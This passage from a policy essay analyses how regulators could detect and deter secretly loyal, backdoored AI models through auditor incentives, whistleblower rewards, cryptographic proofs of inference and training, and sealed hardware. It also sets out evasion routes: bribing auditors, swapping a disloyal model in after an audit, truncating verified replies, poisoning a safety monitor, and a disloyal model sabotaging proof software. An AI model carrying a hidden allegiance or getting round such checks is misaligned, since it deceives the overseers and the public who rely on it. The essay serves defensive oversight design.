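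The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the audits that deterrence requires, because the developer doesn't decide whether an examination takes place. But the Act doesn't set a minimum number of examinations or require random selection, so a developer has little basis for estimating its chance of facing one.

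## What if an auditor or an insider helps to hide it?

The analysis so far assumes that every auditor who finds a hidden allegiance reports it. But a developer that can't fool an auditor might bribe the auditor instead, and an auditor who depends on developers for work might be lenient without a bribe.

### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of this problem in 1986. An overseer can't observe an agent directly, so it sends a supervisor, who learns the truth and reports back. The agent can pay the supervisor to change the report. In the case of hidden allegiances, the overseer is a regulator, the supervisor is an auditor and the agent is the implanter.

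If the auditor keeps quiet, the implanter keeps the gain, *G*. If the auditor reports the allegiance and punishment follows, the implanter loses the gain and suffers the penalty, *L*. Silence is therefore worth up to *G* + *L* to the implanter, or σ(*G* + *L*) if only a share σ of findings leads to punishment. An auditor who cares only about money will report the allegiance if the reward, *R*, at least matches the largest bribe:

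*R* ≥ σ(*G* + *L*)

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme because the auditor keeps everything the report recovers. In their model, the overseer can always afford the reward because it recovers the agent's gain as money. A regulator can't recover political influence as cash. For the company facing a $300 million fine over a $100 million gain, with σ at 45%, the reward would have to be about $180 million. If the gain were control of a government, which someone might value at $10 billion, the reward would have to exceed $4.6 billion, and a $300 million fine would not cover it.

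Huge rewards also tempt auditors to accuse the innocent. Kofman and Lawarrée rule this out by assuming that a truthful auditor has proof and that nobody can frame the agent. But evidence of a hidden allegiance is often ambiguous, so an auditor could threaten an honest developer with a damaging report.

Auditors who risk punishment themselves need smaller rewards. An earlier paper, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), models internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. It finds that it may be best to send external auditors at random.

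A simple version shows how this could work for AI. Let *y* be the chance that an honest outside auditor follows the company's own auditor, and *P* the penalty for an inside auditor caught lying. Assume that both auditors are certain to find the allegiance and that punishment always follows. A bribe is then worth at most (1 − *y*)(*G* + *L*) to the implanter, because the outsider may expose the allegiance anyway, and the inside auditor will refuse anything below *R* + *yP*. Bribery stops working when:

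*y* ≥ (*G* + *L* − *R*)/(*G* + *L* + *P*)

The table assumes a reward of $1 million, a penalty for the auditor equivalent to $50 million, and an implanter whose penalty equals the gain:

| Implanter's stake (*G* + *L*) | Outside checks needed to keep the inside auditor honest | Outside checks needed with no inside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 15% | 50% |
| $100 million | 66% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 95% | 50% |

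An inside auditor lets the regulator skip most of its outside checks when the stake is small, but the regulator does better to ignore the inside auditor and rely on its own checks when the stake is large.

Heavier penalties can backfire because they raise the bribe that the guilty party will offer, as Kofman and Lawarrée point out. In the first row, *G* and *L* are both $5 million, and outside checks are needed 15% of the time. If *L* rises to $20 million, keeping the inside auditor honest takes outside checks 32% of the time. Outside checks alone would now deter at 20%, but that is still more than 15%. The regulator can avoid this increase by raising the auditor's penalty as well.

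A bribed auditor could help hide an allegiance without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport from paying one to stop monitoring. Someone auditing an AI model could run a few standard tests that the model is sure to pass and truthfully report that the tests found nothing. This would be hard to punish unless the regulator had specified what the audit must include.

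### When two auditors police each other

What if no auditor is incorruptible? Kofman and Lawarrée's answer in 1996 was to send two at once and set them against each other. If their reports disagree, the one with proof gets a reward and the liar is punished. An implanter with a stake of $40 million can now offer each auditor at most $20 million. With a reward of $21 million and a penalty equivalent to $25 million, one auditor's payoffs are:

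| | Other auditor tells the truth | Other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tells the truth** | 0 | $21 million |
| **Lies** | −$5 million | $20 million |

An auditor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other auditor does. Adding the second auditor also cuts the necessary reward from the implanter's whole stake to just over half of it.

This works only if the auditors can't coordinate. Kofman and Lawarrée note that the auditors must not communicate and that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. They think a large pool of auditors would help. The pool of AI auditors is small, and organisations that expect to work alongside each other for years would have the opportunity and a motive to protect one another.

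Two auditors also cost twice as much, so a regulator might send the second after only some of the clean reports. This can fail however harsh the penalty is. If neither auditor knows who went first, and each expects the other to take a bribe, then neither fears exposure. Always telling them their order doesn't help either, because the first auditor knows that the implanter can afford to bribe the second.

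Kofman and Lawarrée propose telling the second auditor about the first only some of the time. An auditor who knows that a colleague has already cleared a guilty developer is sure of the reward and will demand a bribe to match. The implanter can't tell which auditors know, so bribery becomes too expensive. For example, if a second auditor follows half of all clean reports and learns of the first in half of those cases, the reward must exceed 80% of the implanter's stake. With a reward of 85%, the penalty for a lying auditor must exceed 2.15 times the stake. The regulator needs fewer audits than if it always sent two auditors, but larger rewards and penalties.

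### If some auditors are corrupt

Some auditors would never take a bribe, but a regulator can't easily tell which ones. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) explain that a regulator who pays auditors to refuse bribes also pays the honest ones, who would have refused anyway. If the regulator tolerates bribery instead, the dishonest auditors make audits a weaker deterrent.

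How much they weaken it depends on how the regulator assigns audits. In this example an honest audit finds 40% of hidden allegiances, independently of earlier audits, and a corrupt auditor always reports a clean model:

| Share of auditors who are corrupt | One audit | Five audits by one randomly chosen auditor | Five audits by five randomly chosen auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 92% | 92% |
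| 5% | 38% | 88% | 91% |
| 20% | 32% | 74% | 85% |
| 50% | 20% | 46% | 67% |

If one auditor does every audit, corruption acts like the shared blind spot κ, because a corrupt auditor misses the allegiance every time. Changing auditors between audits means that corruption instead lowers the probability of detection per audit, which more audits can overcome.

If a developer chooses its own auditor and can recognise a corrupt one, its risk of detection falls to zero if at least one is available to hire. With ten auditing firms, each with a 5% chance of being corrupt, there is a 40% chance that at least one is.

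### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors can become lenient without taking bribes if the firms they examine also hire them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, polluting factories had to hire auditors for yearly environmental audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

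The old system had formal safeguards. An auditor could serve a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about $480 per audit on average, while taking all the measurements at a textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors presumably made up readings.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories for new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of $900 from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

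Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better auditors.

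Average emissions from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which could expect the regulator's harshest penalties. An honest audit therefore changed behaviour because punishment was likely to follow.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on each other. Repeat measurements do little if a reputation for leniency still attracts customers, and a generous flat fee doesn't prevent side payments if nobody checks the results.

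AI developers often choose their assessors too, as OpenAI did for its first embedded assessments. Under random assignment, a regulator would license a pool of auditors and draw one for each audit. Because so few organisations are qualified, the regulator would also have to exclude any that had recently worked for the developer.

Under central payment, developers would pay a levy and the regulator would set auditors' fees. Low fees would buy only the lower assurance levels, at which auditors largely take the company's word. Generous fees would also make an auditor's licence more valuable, so auditors would have more to lose by helping a developer cheat. According to *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors*, a government can keep taxpayers honest with few audits if it lets auditors earn unusually high profits and threatens to revoke the licences of those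 who help tax evaders. An AI auditor whose licence brought in an extra $2 million a year for ten years would not risk it for a small bribe, but might for $50 million.

Back-checks would be less effective than in Gujarat because a second AI audit is much less reliable than a second pollution reading. If a regulator repeats 20% of audits and each repeat has a 40% chance of finding a hidden allegiance, an auditor who covers one up has an 8% chance of exposure. To deter bribery, the penalty would then have to be at least 12.5 times the bribe. An honest auditor may also miss an allegiance that a second auditor finds, so a disagreement doesn't prove corruption.

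A regulator could instead give auditors models in which researchers have planted an allegiance. Given ten such models, an auditor who normally finds 40% of allegiances would find one or none about 5% of the time. A careless auditor who finds 10% would find one or none 74% of the time. The regulator could base accuracy pay on these tests, but they would catch a bribed auditor only if auditors couldn't tell the test models from the bribing developer's models.

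### Two insiders who defeated the checks

Sometimes the people who run a check corrupt it. Grigory Rodchenkov ran the laboratory that tested athletes for drugs at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi and, with the support of state officials, helped Russian athletes escape detection. Observers from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) attended the Games but did not discover the scheme.

Insiders exposed the scheme. In December 2014 a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency and his wife, a runner, described widespread doping in Russian athletics on German television. Rodchenkov lost his job as a result of the WADA inquiry that followed, and he left for the United States. In May 2016 he told The New York Times about Sochi. WADA then appointed the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren to investigate, and his team found physical evidence of tampering in samples kept since the Games. But in 2018 the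 Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the sanctions on 28 Russian athletes because it considered the evidence against each of them insufficient.

Eddie Tipton, the information-security director of an association that ran lottery games for several American states, rigged some of the draws. In December 2010 he bought a ticket in Iowa that won a Hot Lotto jackpot of $16.5 million. A year later, a lawyer tried to claim the prize for a trust in Belize. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket, and the trust withdrew its claim. In October 2014 investigators published security video of the purchase, and people who had worked with Tipton recognised him. After a jury convicted him in 2015, a tip about his brother's earlier jackpot led investigators to rigged draws in other states, going back to 2005.

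In both cases, outsiders needed help from people who knew the culprit or the scheme, and old evidence then confirmed what those people said. This is another reason to make AI developers archive every version of a model. But the delays were long, and a principal seeking power might have achieved it in the two years between the Sochi Games and Rodchenkov's confession. Tipton also had to collect his winnings, which exposed him to questions, and someone who wants a model to tilt policy advice does not need to take a similar step.

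### Insiders as a source of detection

Employees also expose many corporate frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. These are some of the groups that brought frauds to light:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
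| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% |

These shares cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't measure how likely a fraud is to be discovered. They do suggest that a regulator relying only on official auditors would miss many cases. In a later version of the study, Dyck and colleagues found that people were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or stood to receive a monetary reward.

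An implanter's risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *ℓ* of talking in any year, the chance of a leak within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *ℓ*)^(*Nt*). Here it is over three years:

| People who know, besides the implanter | *ℓ* = 0.5% | *ℓ* = 2% | *ℓ* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 45% | 79% |
| 50 | 53% | 95% | more than 99% |

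The yearly rates are guesses, and real conspirators don't decide independently. An implanter would choose the most loyal colleagues, which lowers the risk of exposure, but one person's confession may prompt others to come forward. Anyone who refuses to take part could also become a witness.

Each extra person who knows the secret also makes silence more expensive, as a second auditor does. An implanter with a stake of $400 million could pay one confidant up to $400 million, but could pay ten confidants only $40 million each. It is much easier to offer a reward for reporting that exceeds $40 million than one that exceeds $400 million, especially if the first person to report also escapes prosecution.

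### What whistleblowers can count on

Most corporate whistleblowers have little to gain. Business Ethics (2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues' conclusion that employees seem to lose by speaking out, except where they can bring a *qui tam* suit. Such a suit lets someone with evidence that a company has cheated the government sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards influenced detection without producing more frivolous suits.

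In the United States, the False Claims Act gives informants between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, which can be three times the government's loss. If a developer sold the government a model for $100 million and concealed its hidden allegiance, an informant might receive $45–90 million, more than the $40 million bribe. The SEC also pays 10–30% of penalties above $1 million for tips about breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors. Neither scheme would clearly cover a model that slants public debate without defrauding anyone.

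California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But an engineer who notices something odd while preparing training data may not hold one of the protected jobs. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime, but a hidden political bias may not be a crime.

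The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and suppliers' staff, who might be the first to notice poisoned data. Neither SB 53 nor the directive provides for a reward, so someone who gives up a highly paid job to report a hidden allegiance could still end up much poorer.

Auditors can make it easier for insiders to talk by confidentially interviewing every engineer who worked on a model. Each engineer then has a chance to raise doubts without having to contact a regulator first. The interviews also force conspirators to lie directly, which may itself be a crime.

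### When fewer people need to know

Automated research could remove many of these potential witnesses. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that senior executives and technical leads will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over, so they would still have access to training after AI had replaced the colleagues who might have reported them.

The number of people who know about a hidden allegiance could greatly affect how effective audits need to be. If an implanter's penalty equals the gain, deterrence requires a 50% chance of being caught. This assumes that punishment always follows, and the figures below also assume that leaks and audits are independent. If ten other people know and each has a 2% yearly chance of talking, an audit needs to find only 8% of allegiances to bring the total chance of being caught to 50%, compared with 47% if only one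 other person knows.

Developers could increase the number of people needed to hide an allegiance by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training data or weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend programmes to detect insider threats, as well as logs that nobody can secretly alter. With such logs, an executive who wanted to hide a change would have to involve the people who maintain the logs or leave evidence behind.

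AI systems could also do some of the monitoring. A developer's research agents could report suspicious instructions to an outside body, but an executive who controls their training might teach them not to. Forethought warns that someone with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor as well as the model. It cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, a model that screens another model's conversations for forbidden content. To prevent this, an outside organisation would have to train the monitor and hold its weights.

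## Can a model be checked without revealing its weights?

The audits most likely to find a hidden allegiance require the weights, a clean earlier version of the model and the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A guilty developer can therefore refuse a deep audit by citing the same legitimate concern about secrecy that an honest developer would have.

### Why an honest party might refuse inspection

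States face the same problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. Such limits could save both sides a lot of money, yet few exist. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy.

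In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack. If openness carries no military risk, an agreement is always possible and the inspections never have to be perfect. If openness is very risky, there may be no level of inspection that suits both sides. Coe and Vaynman find this obstacle in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

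Suppose joining an audit scheme is worth $150 million to a developer after costs, as in the earlier example, and the theft of its weights would cost it $20 billion. The developer will then accept audits only if they add no more than 0.75 percentage points to the chance of a theft. But audits deter only if their detection probability reaches the threshold *T*. If every audit that thorough adds more risk than that, a voluntary scheme cannot work.

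AI looks hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study technologies with both civilian and military uses. According to the summary in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argue that inspectors need more access when a banned use is hard to distinguish from a permitted one, and learn more secrets when the technology is closely integrated with others. A disloyal model looks just like a loyal one, and the weights an auditor would search are the developer's main product.

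Others are more hopeful. *The Manhattan Trap* considers arms control for AI in general unlikely, but argues that limits on superintelligence could succeed even without an ideal balance between transparency and security. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, checking compliance with AI agreements would be no harder than nuclear verification has been. That preparation includes developing affordable inspection methods that protect secrets and setting up a partial verification system early so that governments can expand it quickly.

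The history that Coe and Vaynman themselves describe supports the idea that better methods can help. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. In later talks, it proposed putting a sensor at one missile factory that would reveal whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but no technical details of other missiles. The two sides reached an agreement in 1987.

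A government also has more power over a developer than one state has over another, because it can make audits compulsory. But forcing a developer to accept an insecure audit could let criminals or a hostile state obtain the weights.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Physicists have proposed a way to reveal even less. Inspectors who oversee the dismantling of nuclear weapons must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its secret design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, electronics that measure the warhead in detail but hide the measurements from the inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that such equipment is complicated and hard to certify. Their 2014 article *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* describes a method that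 never measures the secret information.

The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each one onto a panel of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in their path, so the pattern would reveal the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern.

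Suppose the agreed total for each detector is 5,000. If a genuine warhead lets 1,000 neutrons through at one point and 3,000 at another, the host preloads the detectors at those points with 4,000 and 2,000. After the test, every detector reads 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image.

A dummy that let 2,000 neutrons through at the first point would produce a reading of 6,000. The host could instead preload a panel to suit the dummy, but it must prepare both panels in advance, and the inspector then decides at random which panel goes behind which object. If the dummy's panel goes behind the reference warhead, the image is wrong. A cheating host therefore has a 50% chance of getting caught in each round. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

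Repetition works well here because the inspector makes a fresh random choice each time. Repeated audits of an AI model often lack this advantage, since an allegiance that evades a method once may evade it every time. The warhead inspection equipment is also hard to build. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wrote in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* that researchers had yet to demonstrate a practical system that rules out snooping.

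The method also requires a real reference warhead. If the reference is a dummy, every matching dummy will pass. Similarly, a developer might prove that the model it runs is identical to the one auditors examined, but that proof is reassuring only if the auditors would have noticed a hidden allegiance.

### Fingerprints, proofs and sealed hardware

The simplest cryptographic tool for this is a commitment, which ties the developer to a particular file without revealing it. The developer combines its weights with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find different weights that produce the same one. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights. If the developer later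 shows an auditor the weights and the random number, the auditor can recompute the string and check whether the weights have changed.

Commitments are very easy to make, and they suit random audits. A developer could commit to its weights by publishing a fingerprint of every model before the regulator chooses which ones to audit.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them. To prove that its committed model gave a particular reply, a developer writes out the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to all the intermediate results. It then encodes the equations as polynomials so that any error makes two polynomials differ when they should be identical.

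The checker can compare the two polynomials at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker picks from 2¹²⁴ points, the chance that they agree at the chosen one is at most about 1 in 2 × 10³¹. Random numbers that cancel out in the check hide the real values, much as the preloaded detectors hide the warhead. In practice, the developer usually derives the "random" point by hashing its own commitments, so it cannot choose a convenient one and anyone can check the proof later.

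Some proofs omit the hiding step, which makes them unsuitable for secret models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast system of this kind and estimates that it would leak a model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

A trusted execution environment relies on sealed hardware instead. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When a program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program, shields its memory from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what is running. An outsider checks the signature before sending the key that decrypts the weights. For an audit, the developer could supply encrypted weights and the auditor could supply secret tests, and the environment would release only the result they had agreed to share. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a related scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in 2025 and called "just a sketch"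 of early research.

Sealed hardware runs the model directly, which avoids the heavy work of constructing a proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that the auditor must also trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 chip's protection. This exclusion matters most when a company's leaders implant the allegiance, because the chips are in their own data centre. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping the audit machine at a neutral site.

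### Is the running model the audited one?

A developer could pass an audit with a clean model and then serve a disloyal one. Proofs of inference could expose such a swap by showing whether a reply came from the model the developer had committed to, but in 2025 they were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a faster system that keeps the parameters private. Solberg reports that it takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, but that figure is for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

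Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works at a much larger scale, and reported tests on a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A single H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. Anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on ordinary processors, without the weights. Before FlashProve, the only system that had produced proofs for this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

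Here is how FlashProve compares with the systems that Solberg and Song published in the same month:

| System | Largest model fully tested | Proving time on one chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches | Checks one token per proof by default |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Gradually leaks the weights |
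| FlashProve-Next (Song) | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per proof | Tolerates many errors |

FlashProve is slower when it handles one request at a time. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, cites 58.8 seconds to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt.

Proving a reply with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as generating it, so no developer would want to prove every reply. But if outsiders picked one reply in a thousand at random after the developer had sent it, proving those replies would add only about 7–9% to the developer's chip time. Suppose a ministry makes 10,000 requests a day and a disloyal model secretly answers ten of them. Provided each proof covers the whole reply, there is a 97% chance that within a year outsiders would pick at least one disloyal reply, which the developer could not prove came from the audited model.

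Leaks are not a concern if a model's weights are already public. A ministry that uses an openly available model through an outside host could ask for a Sable proof of every reply. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or $640 a day for 10,000 requests.

An implanter could still exploit gaps in existing systems. FlashProve has an option to check every token of a reply, but Solberg explains that this option uses a looser standard and still passes replies that the provider has cut short. A developer could therefore remove an unwelcome final paragraph. The provider must also publish a new fingerprint after 16 million requests. Outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether the weights are the same, so the provider would have to prove that too.

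FlashProve and Sable also require the developer to serve a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Most models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can differ from one run to the next. Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. An auditor should examine the whole-number version, since testing the original might miss a difference in behaviour.

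Song's system works with the ordinary version by checking random parts of the calculation and allowing for rounding. But its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation or just under half of the tokens. Reducing this tolerance to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by substituting a cheaper model, but someone implanting a hidden allegiance might need to change only one recommendation in a long report.

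A developer could also change a model's behavior with hidden prompts. Song's fingerprint covers these as well as the weights, which would help with cases like the altered instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's remarks about South Africa. The fingerprint does not show whether information from outside tools is true, so an implanter could leave the model unchanged and slant its search results.

The proof software also has to be trustworthy. Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and a disloyal model could in principle put a flaw into the system meant to expose it. Partly because Claude's choices are hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise the paper, these formal proofs and the running code all match.

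### Proving how a developer trained a model

A proof of training shows that a committed model came from running a declared procedure on a committed dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it so that anyone who can produce a valid proof must have a dataset from which the procedure yields that model. The proof reveals neither the data nor the model.

Most early systems handled only simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that works in two stages. The developer first proves that it trained its committed model on its committed data. Auditors can then ask for any calculation on the hidden data or weights, along with a proof that the answer is right.

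Training is much harder to prove than a single reply because it takes many steps, each depending on the last. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The researchers consider such proofs impractical for large language models with current techniques.

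A cheaper option is for the developer to publish fingerprints of its data and of intermediate versions of the model during training, so that it can't rewrite the records later. Auditors could then repeat randomly chosen segments of the training and compare the results, allowing for rounding. But if the developer had lied about only one of 10,000 segments, auditors who repeated 20 of them would have a 0.2% chance of choosing that one.

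Even a perfect proof of training would not show that a model is free of hidden allegiances. If a developer's leaders put 250 poisoned documents into the dataset and then trained exactly as they declared, the proof would be correct but the model would still be poisoned. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes certificates of how well a model performs on new data, but it excludes attacks in which the provider can choose or forge the dataset.

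Such a proof would still help an auditor, because the developer could no longer train on one dataset and show the auditor a cleaner one. By the earlier estimates, this could keep the chance of detection, *d*, at 40–80%, whereas falsified records might cut it to 0–20%. But the auditor must still recognise the poison, which may be impossible if the data looks as harmless as the text that Talaei and colleagues used to implant a preference for owls.

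### Proving that a model passes a test

Liang and colleagues have the developer prove a model's test results instead of its training, which would take more computation. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves the model's score. This order stops the developer from adjusting the model to suit the questions. The test could measure how well the model predicts text, how fairly it treats different groups or how reliably it refuses harmful requests. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a test sequence of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second.

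A regulator could use proofs of inference in the same way when it searches for hidden allegiances. Testing 25 likely principals under 200 conditions takes about 100,000 conversations. At 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve could process them in about 11 days on one chip. The developer could not switch to a clean model when it recognised the auditors. But the proofs would not make the auditors' questions any better at exposing an allegiance. When Lamerton and Roger questioned their disloyal models without naming the politician, the answers revealed nothing, and a proof would only have shown that those answers came from the models being tested.

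The more promising methods do more than query the model. Kane and colleagues, for example, fine-tune the suspect model, so a zero-knowledge version of their method would have to prove that the training steps were carried out correctly. Sealed hardware suits such methods better because it can run them directly.

An audit that finds 40% of hidden allegiances in an ordinary laboratory will not find more just because it runs inside a sealed chip. It might find fewer, because the developer and the auditor have to agree on the program in advance. In Anthropic's blind auditing exercise, one team noticed that the model mentioned an Oxford study and then searched the training data for it. A fixed program might not follow up that clue. But sealed hardware can keep the auditor's tests secret, which makes it harder for an implanter to practise against them.

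### Auditors on the premises

A simpler alternative is to let auditors examine the weights at the developer's offices but take nothing away. They could bring their own tools and use a computer with no internet connection, while the developer's staff inspect everything that leaves the room. Auditors could follow unexpected clues, compare versions of the model and question engineers.

This arrangement protects weights better than it protects ideas. At four bits per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. A 50-kilobyte written report is 4 million times smaller, so auditors could not smuggle the weights out in it. But a valuable training technique might fit in one sentence, and the auditors could remember it when they next worked for a competitor.

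Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party can ease the conflict between states by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. But both sides have to trust the third party, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq. An AI regulator could bar auditors from working for rival developers for several years and screen them for links to foreign intelligence services.

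If supervised access added 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $20 billion theft, it would cost the developer $100 million on average, less than the $150 million the scheme is worth to it. If auditors took a copy away and this added 3 percentage points, the average cost would be $600 million, and the developer would refuse.

Because the developer controls the premises, it could show the auditors a clean model. The auditors should compute the fingerprint of the weights they receive and compare it with the published one. The developer would then prove that randomly chosen replies from the running model came from weights with the same fingerprint.

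Suppose that conversation alone finds 10% of allegiances and an examination on the premises finds 40%. An implanter can either submit the disloyal model to the audit or swap it in afterwards, when proofs of replies would expose it 97% of the time. This is the risk on each route, assuming that nothing else would reveal a swap:

| Checks | Submit the disloyal model | Swap it in later | Risk on the safer route |
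|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Examination on the premises | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Conversation and proofs of replies | 10% | 97% | 10% |
| Examination on the premises and proofs of replies | 40% | 97% | 40% |

If the penalty is twice the gain, the deterrence threshold is 33%, and only the last combination reaches it. Access to the weights raises *d* from 10% to 40%, and the proofs prevent substitution. A developer that won't let auditors see the weights might accept the same examination if it ran in sealed hardware, but the risk on the safer route would still be at most 40%.

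## How well have weapons inspections deterred cheating?

Weapons inspectors have faced determined, well-funded cheats for decades. Defectors, wars and changes of government have revealed some of what the inspectors missed, so their record is unusually useful for judging whether inspections deter cheating. The IAEA runs the largest inspection system, which checks that states do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into bombs.

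### How nuclear inspectors set their effort

The IAEA first defines how much material matters. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency then estimates how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, and tries to notice a theft in about that time. The table combines the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the standard detection goals in its 2001 edition:

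| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for noticing a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unused | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

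A state that stole plutonium metal could have weapon parts ready before the next monthly inspection. The agency accepts longer gaps between inspections in states where it has found no sign of secret nuclear activity, and it now sets targets for each state individually.

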